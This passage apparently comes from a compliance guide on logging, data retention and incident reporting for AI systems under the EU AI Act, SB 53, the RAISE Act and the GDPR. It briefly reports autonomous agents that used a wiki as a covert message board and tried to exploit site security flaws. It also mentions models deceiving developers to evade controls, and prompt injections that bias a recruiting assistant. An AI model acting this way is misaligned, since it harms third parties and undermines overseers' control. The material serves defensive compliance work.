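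A legal hold suspends deletion of records that an investigation or court case may need. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends such holds so that routine deletion doesn't destroy evidence. A hold can't recover records that have already been deleted, so the responder should be able to place one within minutes, day or night. The responder should specify which sessions or accounts the hold covers and set a date for review, because a hold on "all assistant data" with no end date amounts to permanent retention.

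The invented service could combine all four. It might keep full prompts for seven days, a restricted 1% sample and all flagged prompts for 180 days, and records without text for a year, and pause deletion of anything related to an open incident. These periods are a judgement, and the service's lawyers may require shorter ones.

Prompts can be deleted without breaking a tamper-evident log if they are stored outside its hash chain. Each record contains a hash computed from the prompt and a long random number, both of which the system stores elsewhere and deletes when the retention period ends. An auditor can still verify the chain after the deletion, but nobody can test guesses about the prompt against the hash without the random number.

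### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes its main logging duties on high-risk systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III and safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I. The recruiter's assistant described at the beginning would probably be high-risk, because Annex III includes software that filters job applications. A company's general mail assistant usually wouldn't be.

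Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. The article specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention attack detectors, but flags and missed attacks help identify risks, so leaving them out would be hard to justify.

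Article 12 doesn't set a retention period either, although summaries often attach one to it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* gives six months, and the OWASP AI Exchange refers to multiple years. The six months come from Article 19 for providers and Article 26 for deployers (organisations that use a system). Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Since Article 12 refers to events, records without the full prompt may be enough for most systems.

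Six months is the minimum, but some operators have reason to keep records longer. The Omnibus made the European Commission's AI Office the supervisor of systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and of systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can order these operators to retain data, and it has five years from an infringement to act. An operator that deleted records of its threshold decisions after six months would have little evidence to offer if the AI Office acted in the fourth year. These records contain hardly any personal data, so privacy is not a good reason to delete them early.

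Providers must also report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first.

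The time in the reviewer field may therefore determine whether a report was late. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities, so it needs their contact details beforehand. Providers must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Revoking an agent's credentials shouldn't conflict with this rule, but retraining the detector on the attack might. Engineers should preserve the old configuration and make any such changes to a copy.

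The Omnibus moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Sources disagree on whether incident reporting moved too. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not the chapter that contains Article 73. On that reading, the reporting duty formally applies already, but no systems are classified as high-risk yet, so the bank's dates are the ones to plan for. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

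Providers may have more guidance by then. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. That September, the Commission published a draft for consultation, with a reporting template (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

### General-purpose models

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the company then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, submits a final report within 60 days after that,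 and keeps the documentation for at least five years.

Recent cases show how uncertain it is which incidents must be reported. Between May and July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and some of the agents also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report.

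Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that OpenAI had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. A developer needs good records to answer such questions, even about incidents it had no duty to report.

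### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

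The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as tampering with model weights, theft of model weights, or loss of control over a model, if any of these three causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event.

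New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers developers of frontier models. It requires them to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A developer subject to both laws should plan for the shorter deadline.

### Which detections lead to a report

| Rule | Who must report | Latest first report | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
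| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
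| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours | 25 May 2018 |

These rules usually don't require a report of a blocked attempt, because reporting depends on harm, a breach or a dangerous loss of control, not on the input's detector score. SB 53's provision on deceptive models is a partial exception, since it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed.

For the recruiter's assistant, a single hidden instruction that wins an applicant an undeserved interview would probably not be a serious incident. An instruction that made the assistant reject every woman who applied might be one, because it could breach EU discrimination law. Even without an attack, the provider might have to report a serious incident if the detector kept wrongly setting aside applications from people who write in a second language and no recruiter looked at them.

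Most operators are more likely to have to report an incident under the GDPR than under any of the AI laws. The company whose mail assistant sent out a price list had no AI incident to report, because the assistant isn't high-risk and the company doesn't develop frontier models. If the file had contained customers' names and addresses, the company would have had 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put those people at risk. If the risk was high, it would also have had to tell the customers. Its contract with the supplier might require it to tell the supplier about the price list too, so the legal team needs the tool-call record on the first day.
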